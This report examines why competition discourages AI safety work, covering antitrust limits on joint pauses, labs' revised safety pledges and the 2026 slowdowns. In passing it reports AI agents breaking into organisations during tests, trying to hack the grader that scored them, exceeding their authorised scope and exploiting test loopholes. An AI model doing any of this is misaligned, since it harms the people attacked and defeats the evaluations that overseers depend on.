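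In early 2026, users appeared to reward an AI company for its principles. On Friday 27 February Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which it said included similar limits. By Saturday Claude had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

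*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 per cent that Saturday. This figure was widely repeated, but it compares one day's uninstalls with the previous day's and doesn't show what share of users left. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent on Saturday and a further 5 per cent on Sunday, but were only 2 per cent lower than a week earlier. ChatGPT also had about 60 times Claude's mobile audience, so a shift in users too small to hurt OpenAI could greatly increase Anthropic's numbers.

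*Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), by the analytics firm Apptopia, shows how long the change lasted. The table gives its monthly estimates of each app's share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps in the United States.

| Month in 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

Claude's gain lasted, and its share had reached roughly 17 per cent by the June edition of Apptopia's figures, about three months after the dispute. The boycott's effect on ChatGPT's share is hard to detect, because that share fell by 3.3 percentage points between January and February, mostly before the dispute, and by the same amount between February and March. It had been falling since at least August 2025, when it stood at 57 per cent, and Apptopia names Google's Gemini as the main beneficiary up to February.

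Many of Claude's new users seem to have added it without giving up ChatGPT. In January 58.3 per cent of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, and by May that proportion had risen, which wouldn't have happened if most newcomers had deleted ChatGPT in protest. A researcher quoted by the University of Maryland (2026) found that OpenAI's active users were roughly flat just after the dispute while Anthropic's rose sharply. He thinks the publicity brought new people to AI assistants in general. In June ChatGPT passed a billion monthly app users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

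Even Claude's gain had several possible causes. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude is suddenly the most popular iPhone app following Pentagon feud*, notes that Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl in early February, and that it released a tool for importing conversations from rival chatbots on the day of the dispute. Three days later it gave free users a memory feature previously limited to paying customers. Claude was already climbing the charts before the Pentagon acted. Given the timing of the jump, the dispute probably brought people in, but they may have stayed because they liked the product.

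According to Digiday's *In graphic detail*, Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract and gained customers as a result. This is evidence against the trap, at least when a refusal is widely reported. But the customers were responding to something they could see. Digiday notes that in the same week, Anthropic dropped a firm pledge to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee their safety, and new users kept coming.

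## Antitrust law and industry agreements to protect quality or safety

When competitors all want to protect an unmeasured good but each would lose by going first, the obvious remedy is to agree to do it together. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, often forbids such agreements. It exists to stop rivals from agreeing to charge more or do less, and an agreement to protect quality can look similar. For example, if car makers agree not to sell faster engines until brakes can handle them, they are also agreeing not to compete on engine speed in the meantime.

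### Two American tests and a European one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law from 1890, bans "every" contract in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would ban most contracts, since any contract limits what somebody may do. Courts therefore divide agreements into two groups. Those in the first are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking why the companies made them or what good they did. Agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are usually illegal per se.

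Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. They look at the facts of the industry and ask whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. In an English case of 1711, a man gave up his bakery and promised not to compete with the new owner in the same area for a limited time. The promise removed a competitor, but it also made the bakery worth buying, so the court upheld it. Not every good reason for an agreement counts as a defense under the rule of reason.

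Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban but exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must not restrict competition more than necessary, and it must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Even a limit on output could in principle meet these conditions, but it rarely would.

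### The engineers who would not bid

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members. From 1964 its code of ethics forbade them to give clients a price that the clients could compare with another engineer's. Clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation before discussing the fee. The US government sued the society over the rule in 1972.

The Society's defence resembled multitask theory. It argued that working out the most economical design for a bridge takes a lot of testing and calculation, and that it is cheaper for the engineer to specify something inefficient and needlessly expensive. If clients chose the lowest bid, engineers would cut back on this work, and buildings would become more expensive and more dangerous. Engineers' fees were about 5 per cent of construction costs. A client who saved a fifth of the fee would therefore save 1 per cent of the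 project's cost, and would lose overall if a careless design added 2 per cent.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The justices held that Congress had already chosen competition, on the assumption that it improves quality and safety as well as price. Neither they nor the trial court decided whether bidding led to worse engineering. The justices said that an exception for engineering would require others for cars, drugs and aircraft parts, and that an industry that thought competition unsuitable for it should ask Congress for an exemption.

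The justices did not object to a client ignoring price, or to an individual engineer refusing to quote a price before understanding the job. Congress had told the federal government to choose engineers in much the way the Society wanted. The freedom to act individually helps buyers who recognise the gap, but it does not help an engineer who loses work by refusing to bid while others do.

The Society's rule was also much broader than its argument supported. It covered simple jobs as well as complicated ones, although the Society had once let members bid abroad where local practice required it. Justice Blackmun, who agreed with the result, would have left open whether courts could ever weigh benefits other than competition when judging a profession's rules. But he thought this rule went too far, because it kept a client from getting competing prices even after giving several engineers the same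 full description of the project.

### Car makers that agreed to clean less

In the 1950s and 1960s the American government encouraged car makers to work together on devices to reduce pollution, and from 1955 they shared their patents. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest makers and their trade association. According to Time, the department alleged that they had cooperated to delay the devices, starting as early as 1953. They would have had a motive to delay, because a maker that fitted a working device early would have shown regulators that its rivals could fit one too, so all of them could save money by waiting for each other.

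The evidence never came to trial. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recorded that a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without bringing charges, and that the automakers refused any settlement that included an admission. The court approved a settlement without one in October 1969. The plaintiffs in a later private case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. So we don't know from these cases how much cleaner American air would have been without the agreement.

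The settlement at first stopped the automakers from sharing confidential emissions technology and from taking a joint position before regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) loosened these terms to allow joint research, but still barred the automakers from agreeing to delay an emissions device or to limit one another's freedom to decide when to install it.

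The European Commission made a similar distinction in 2021, in a case where the carmakers did admit the facts. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had met regularly to discuss diesel technology. Their cars injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills. They also let one another know that none of them would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, though they had the technology to do so.

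The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the arrangement. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for holding back technical development, without any price fixing or market division. The Commission accepted other parts of the cooperation, such as a common design for the AdBlue filler neck.

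In Bénabou and Tirole's model, employers who collude offer incentives that are too weak, and the carmakers' agreement had a similar effect on exhaust cleaning. Competition might not have done much better. Buyers could hardly compare diesels' nitrogen oxide emissions before on-road tests became routine, so a carmaker that fitted a larger AdBlue tank might have won few customers. But an unusually clean car would at least have shown regulators what was possible.

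### What is a better chicken worth?

The Dutch "Chicken of Tomorrow" agreement is closer to what the theory of the trap recommends. Supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors planned to replace the cheapest supermarket chicken with meat from slower-growing birds that had a little more space, and they promised some environmental improvements. A supermarket that dropped the cheapest chicken on its own might have lost customers, but under the agreement its rivals would have dropped it too.

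In 2015 the Dutch competition authority, ACM, assessed the plan under the European test and asked whether consumers would get a fair share of the benefit. It used a survey to estimate what the improvements were worth to consumers. Such surveys typically ask people to choose between products that differ in price and quality. If half choose a fillet from a better-treated bird when it costs 50 cents more than the ordinary one, the typical shopper values the better treatment at about 50 cents.

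| Per kilo of chicken fillet | Amount |
|---|---|
| Willingness to pay for animal welfare | €0.68 |
| Willingness to pay for the environment and public health | €0.14 |
| Total willingness to pay | €0.82 |
| Expected price rise | €1.46 |
| Net loss to consumers | €0.64 |

ACM concluded that the plan would leave consumers worse off and did not qualify for an exemption. It also doubted that the agreement was necessary, since shoppers who wanted chicken raised under better welfare conditions could already buy it.

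This method puts a price on the unmeasured good, which did not happen in the American engineers' case. But it counts a chicken's suffering only to the extent that shoppers would pay to prevent it, just as a car's reviews give no weight to the people who breathe its exhaust. An average also hides disagreement. Suppose a fifth of shoppers would pay €2 and the rest 50 cents, for an average of 80 cents. The first group can already buy the better chicken, and the agreement would make everyone else pay for something they value at a third of its cost.

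A shopper may also be willing to pay more for a rule that covers everyone than for a higher standard in her own chicken fillet, because her purchase alone hardly changes how farmers treat chickens. This resembles the preference of the students who would have paid to have their whole college leave TikTok but wanted to be paid to leave it by themselves. A survey about individual purchases would not measure the extra value she places on the rule.

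When ACM looked again in 2020, it found that chickens sold in Dutch supermarkets were raised to higher welfare standards than the agreement would have required. The supermarkets had introduced their own standards under pressure from campaigners who attacked them by name for selling the cheapest birds. So an agreement proved unnecessary, at least once publicity had made the unmeasured good visible. The joint plan may have prompted the supermarkets to act, but it was not what kept them from lowering their standards later.

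### What rivals may still do together

European authorities have approved agreements that restrict choice to protect something buyers undervalue. In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine makers to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines. Buyers would also recover that cost through lower electricity bills, so the agreement was easier to justify than the one on chicken.

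The Commission's 2023 guidelines explain how it will treat agreements on sustainability, a term that covers pollution, human rights and animal welfare, among other things. Companies can count what buyers gain from using a better product and what buyers would pay to spare other people or animals harm. They can also count benefits to the wider public, but only if the buyers substantially overlap with the people who benefit. For example, drivers who pay for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. But Europeans who pay more for cotton grown with less water in a distant country mostly don't benefit from the water saved, so this gain might not count even if it is large.

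Under the guidelines, a common sustainability standard is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the process is open, nobody has to join, members may exceed the standard, outsiders can use it, and members share no more confidential information than necessary. The standard must also either not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or have members who together hold no more than 20 per cent of the market. A standard that fails these conditions is not automatically illegal, but its members need to justify it in the usual way.

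American law also gives some protection to joint research and to organisations that set technical standards. Courts must judge both under the rule of reason, and participants that notify the government in advance can be made to pay only for the actual damage they cause, not three times that amount. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Such information, like a bank's warning to its rivals about malicious software, does not reveal what a company plans to charge. Congress added a statutory exemption the next year.

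Companies may also do together what the law requires each of them to do. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate those models and reduce their risks. This raises the minimum safety standard for all of these developers without requiring them to agree on anything.

### Could AI developers agree to pause?

Several heads of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that American law might forbid the companies to agree on a slowdown. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and rivals stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The table gives his assessment of the scheme's four versions,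 mostly from a longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025).

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers promise one another to pause after a failed test | High, because a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se |
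| Shared auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, which tells them all when to pause | Uncertain, because one company's failure still stops another's work |
| Legal duty | A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

The terms that make a pause work also make it look like a cartel. Rivals will trust a pause more if each commits to it, lets the others check its compliance, and faces a penalty for breaking it. In court, the same terms would prove that an agreement existed.

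Even if a judge applied the rule of reason, an agreement might still fail, because the engineers' case suggests that safety does not count as a benefit under the rule. Felstead thinks courts might be more generous to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from them. He also mentions sports leagues, which are allowed to agree on rules because matches could not take place without them. That comparison seems weak for a pause, since AI companies already sell models without one.

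A pause is the hardest case, but other agreements raise antitrust problems too. If developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models so that none would have to cut its testing budget, they would be fixing prices, even if they spent the money well. A shared test for dangerous abilities would carry much less legal risk, provided each company decided for itself how to respond to the results.

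European law at least has a test that a pause could pass. Because so many people use chatbots, buyers and beneficiaries would overlap far more than in the case of cotton. But an authority would have to estimate how much a pause reduced the risk of disaster and compare that with what users lost by waiting for better models. The calculation for chicken was simpler, and it still left out much of what people cared about.

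### Is the law really in the way?

Some lawyers think companies exaggerate the antitrust problem. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over exemptions suggests. In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no antitrust waiver to do so, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

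Others worry that antitrust law deters companies from starting joint projects at all. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models, but only on models already available to the public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that legal uncertainty may be holding back deeper work on unreleased models. That may be so, but both companies also had a commercial reason to keep unreleased models from a competitor.

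The two sides are partly talking about different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing information about vulnerabilities and misuse from discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development. The first resembles the information sharing that the agencies approved in 2014, and Lehane's talks appear to be mostly of this kind. A person can therefore believe both that the law allows plenty of joint safety work and that it forbids a joint slowdown.

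By 21 September, nine days after the call for a slowdown, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google faced a claim that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Executives who publicly endorse the same idea have not necessarily made an agreement, and American courts generally require more than similar behaviour by rivals to find one. But even a company that did nothing wrong can spend years and a great deal of money proving it.

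### Safety as a cover for collusion

Reports differ on how broad an antitrust exemption the AI companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a narrow waiver for safety measures. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

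Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects that big companies want rules and exemptions that keep competitors out, which he calls "moat-digging". A safety standard that cost £50 million a year to meet would take half a per cent of revenue from a company that takes in £10 billion, but would force a start-up with revenue of £20 million to close. The standard might still be worth having, but the companies that write it gain from making it expensive even where the expense doesn't improve safety. A slowdown would also protect the leaders' position if it meant that each of them faced new models from the others less often.

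Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse". ProMarket warned that a coalition of companies to defend against AI-enabled attacks could become a front for a cartel. As a check, it suggested that companies describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would expect to challenge the plan. The American car makers also had official encouragement to cooperate, so someone would have to keep monitoring the companies after they received the letter.

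In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous opinions from antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One preferred guidance to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition case by case, because that weighing might contradict the engineers' ruling. Another pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competition. The Chamber chose the experts and quotes only some of them, so their answers don't measure opinion in the profession.

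The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors at the end of the Biden administration without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained about this when it asked for guidance on AI safety. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. In September Stanley Woodward, the head of the antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, and the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. The guidance it issued in December is about companies' own use of AI and their compliance with existing laws (Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Guidance on collaboration would bind only the agencies, so state governments and private plaintiffs could still sue, though a court might find the guidance persuasive.

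In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a narrower proposal in Congress, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). According to the Office of Senator Schiff, the bill would give developers an affirmative defence if they are sued for collaborating in good faith solely to address certain AI security risks. These reportedly include loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill.

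According to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, the bill would cover limited delays or restrictions as well as shared information. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and a court could stop any arrangement that harmed competition or worsened the security risks. The bill might protect rivals that delayed a model for a few weeks to fix a shared vulnerability, but it looks less suited to an open-ended slowdown of the whole industry. An unnamed source quoted by Bloomberg said lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill by September.

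Felstead considers a law requiring companies to stop at specified danger thresholds the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June he saw no sign that Congress would pass one soon. By September senators were negotiating a bill to require safeguards and give the government a role in testing. That bill would raise the minimum safety standard for American developers but would not by itself make them pause. Neither kind of law would stop a developer in another country from continuing.

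## AI developers' safety pledges and pauses under competition

Until there is a law or a lawful agreement to slow down, an AI developer that wants more time for safety work has to slow down alone. Customers notice if its next model is late, but they can hardly tell whether the extra time made it safer.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that professional testers could also miss a dangerous ability before release, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. In 2025, according to the report, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a company will manage risks as its models become more capable. Most such measures are voluntary, so a company can promise to put safety ahead of speed and then rewrite the promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

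### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. But OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

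OpenAI set conditions for making such an adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The condition about overall risk may not restrain OpenAI much. Suppose a rival releases a model that helps criminals break into company networks. Because criminals could then get that help elsewhere, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that relaxing its own safeguards would add little danger. A third developer could then make the same argument, citing both companies. Each might stay more careful than the first rival, but all their standards would have fallen. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The clause shows that OpenAI expected this pressure and allowed for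 it, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI ever lowered a safeguard because of a rival.

The framework also gives priority only to risks that are measurable, as well as plausible, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The same revision moved persuasion, such as the use of a chatbot to sway voters, out of the framework and into other company rules. OpenAI did not say it did this because persuasion is hard to measure, but gradual damage to public debate would be unlikely to meet those criteria however serious it became.

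In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic therefore kept the pledge only for the situation in which a pause would be least likely to let competitors overtake it.

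Both revisions fit the prediction from multitask theory that strongly motivated people hold out longer as the reward for the measured task grows, but eventually give way. But a developer that cared only about safety, and not about money, might also refuse to promise a pause, because if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones will build the most capable models.

### The slowdowns of 2026

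Within months, both companies slowed down anyway. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says the agents also tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

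On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the pause covered training aimed at preparing models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If that applied to all its work, OpenAI would need 120 computers to do what 100 did before, and this overhead would continue after the two-week pause ended.

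This pause did end. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classed the GPT-6 Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. OpenAI began releasing the model that week, with stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's summer slowdown affected more of the company. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also gave safeguard and security work to researchers who normally handled pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment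 and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In September OpenAI paused again, this time suspending training and testing of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links the decision to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

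It is unclear when the September pause ended, or whether it has ended completely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, still described the company as slowing its work where safety required it, by interrupting training or withholding a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

On 30 November Amodei announced another delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The models already on sale were unaffected. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

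### What did slowing down cost?

OpenAI said its September pause had come at a competitive cost, and gave that as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Outsiders have little evidence of how large the cost was. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. In late September, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) gave a figure of nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources, though the two figures may not count the same things. This revenue came from models already on sale. A training pause would reduce sales only later, when the next model arrived late or was weaker than a rival's.

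Rivals kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei's proposals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

However, these companies have so far given up weeks of work without any sign of collapse, which counts against the strongest version of the trap. They haven't shown that a developer could give up six months or a year.

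Most of the slowdowns also followed incidents that the whole industry was discussing. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher: "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events." After a public break-in, carrying on as before also hurts a developer, as was the case when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of how a developer treats harms that nobody sees.

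OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence, because the fault appeared in the company's own tests and customers might not have learned of it before release. But OpenAI made the decision during a scandal about agents that exceeded their instructions, and releasing another such agent would have been very embarrassing.

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence against the trap, if Amodei's account is right. His description of the race suggests that no American developer has much of a lead, so Anthropic seems to have done more than its February policy required. The delay isn't over, though, and the company may extend it. Anthropic also announced the delay in an essay asking for legislation, where a sacrifice helps to persuade people.

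### Can a good example pay?

Amodei thinks restraint can benefit the company that shows it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes it can counteract a commercial race to the bottom that he considers "very real".

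Here reputation affects a developer through its staff instead of its customers, which is plausible because an AI researcher can judge a developer's safety work far better than a subscriber can. But Amodei is describing his own company's success. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that applicants may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. A developer also has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, as Amodei admits, and staying ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

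### A model of who pays for safety

Customers often use AI models through companies that didn't develop them. A travel agency, for example, may build its booking chatbot on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that competition among such agencies can encourage safety even while the developer does too little.

In Tsoy's model, one provider serves several competing firms. The provider chooses how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, adds safety training of its own and decides how much to produce. The firm's cost per unit of output is

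c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the provider's safety training and *k* is the firm's own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general training carries over to the firm's task. The cost with a perfectly trained model is *a*, and the rest is the cost of avoidable accidents. The accident cost depends on *b* and falls as training increases, at a rate determined by β.

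If an agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. A safer chatbot therefore lowers the agency's costs and lets it win business from other agencies. Moving business from one agency to another doesn't raise their combined profits, so the agencies would make more money in total if they all did less safety training.

The table applies Tsoy's formulas to firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1), with β set at 1. It assumes the firms still do some of the training themselves. The total training behind each firm's product is set at 100 for two competing firms.

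| Number of firms | Safety training under competition | Safety training that maximizes joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 |

In this case, having more firms pushes safety further above the level that a cartel of the same firms would choose. But safety itself is 17 per cent lower than with fewer firms, because each firm sells less and so gains less from lowering its unit cost.

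The provider's safety training makes every firm's product safer, but the provider collects only part of the benefit in fees. Suppose it charges a subscription and captures half of the gain, and ρ is 0.5. By Tsoy's formulas, it then does a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry, provided the firms still add some of their own. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each bargains separately.

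A mandatory safety minimum can raise investment, though a strict one may drive the provider out of the market. Subsidizing the provider could also help, and the government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

These results depend on accidents costing the deploying firms money. If bad advice harms a customer who never finds out, *b* is zero for that harm, and no firm has a reason to train against it. Tsoy also considers a version in which the provider is liable for accidents and finds similar results. He leaves out catastrophic risks. His main model has only one provider, so we can't use it to predict whether Anthropic would spend less on safety because Google was about to release a better model. In it, he also assumes that more safety training never makes an AI system less useful.

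### Attempts to move together

In June Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It said a pause would work only if the leading developers joined and could credibly show that they had slowed down. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments must determine the rules, not companies acting alone. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

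By the start of September, the leading developers had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Fortune reports that some people in the industry credited the letter with the summer's pauses, but the break-ins explain them at least as well.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, some of which he called "legally challenging" because of antitrust law. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

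Anthropic promised access to evaluators without waiting for other developers to do the same, and OpenAI followed. This is a small example of the race to the top that Amodei describes, though a company gives up less by granting access than by pausing for a long time. Thezvi says that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

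On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that broke it would risk harm to its reputation but not a fine.

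On 30 November both companies asked for something stronger. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before developers cross each new threshold of ability. OpenAI says it is caught in a competitive trap itself, and Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that common standards would avoid "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage".

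OpenAI suggests basing its thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model considerably more capable. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

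Amodei wants a law that applies only to the most advanced developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could be used to build its successors, with an exception for safety work. Regulators could also block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposes no figures. thezvi thinks a determined company could probably game any rules for risk reports.

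Amodei's main argument for mandatory rules is that a single company that ignores them could endanger the public. In most of the other markets, one honest competitor did some good whatever its rivals did. Diners at a clean restaurant, for example, were safer even if the kitchen next door was filthy. But a rival's model could still harm a careful AI developer's customers, so even if a company can slow down alone, doing so may not achieve much.

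### Competition between states

Governments can make rules for every developer within their borders, but they also compete with each other. In late September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). The remark doesn't show whether his government prefers faster AI development regardless of what China does or would accept a slower pace if China did too.

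Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because he expects great benefits from it. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would show whether competition is what prevents a pause. Amodei clearly wants a slower pace for everyone, but he may oppose a stop whatever the terms.

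He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of it. He also supports export controls on the chips that China needs for AI. If the controls lengthen the American lead, American developers can be more careful with less risk of being overtaken, but the controls may make China less willing to cooperate.

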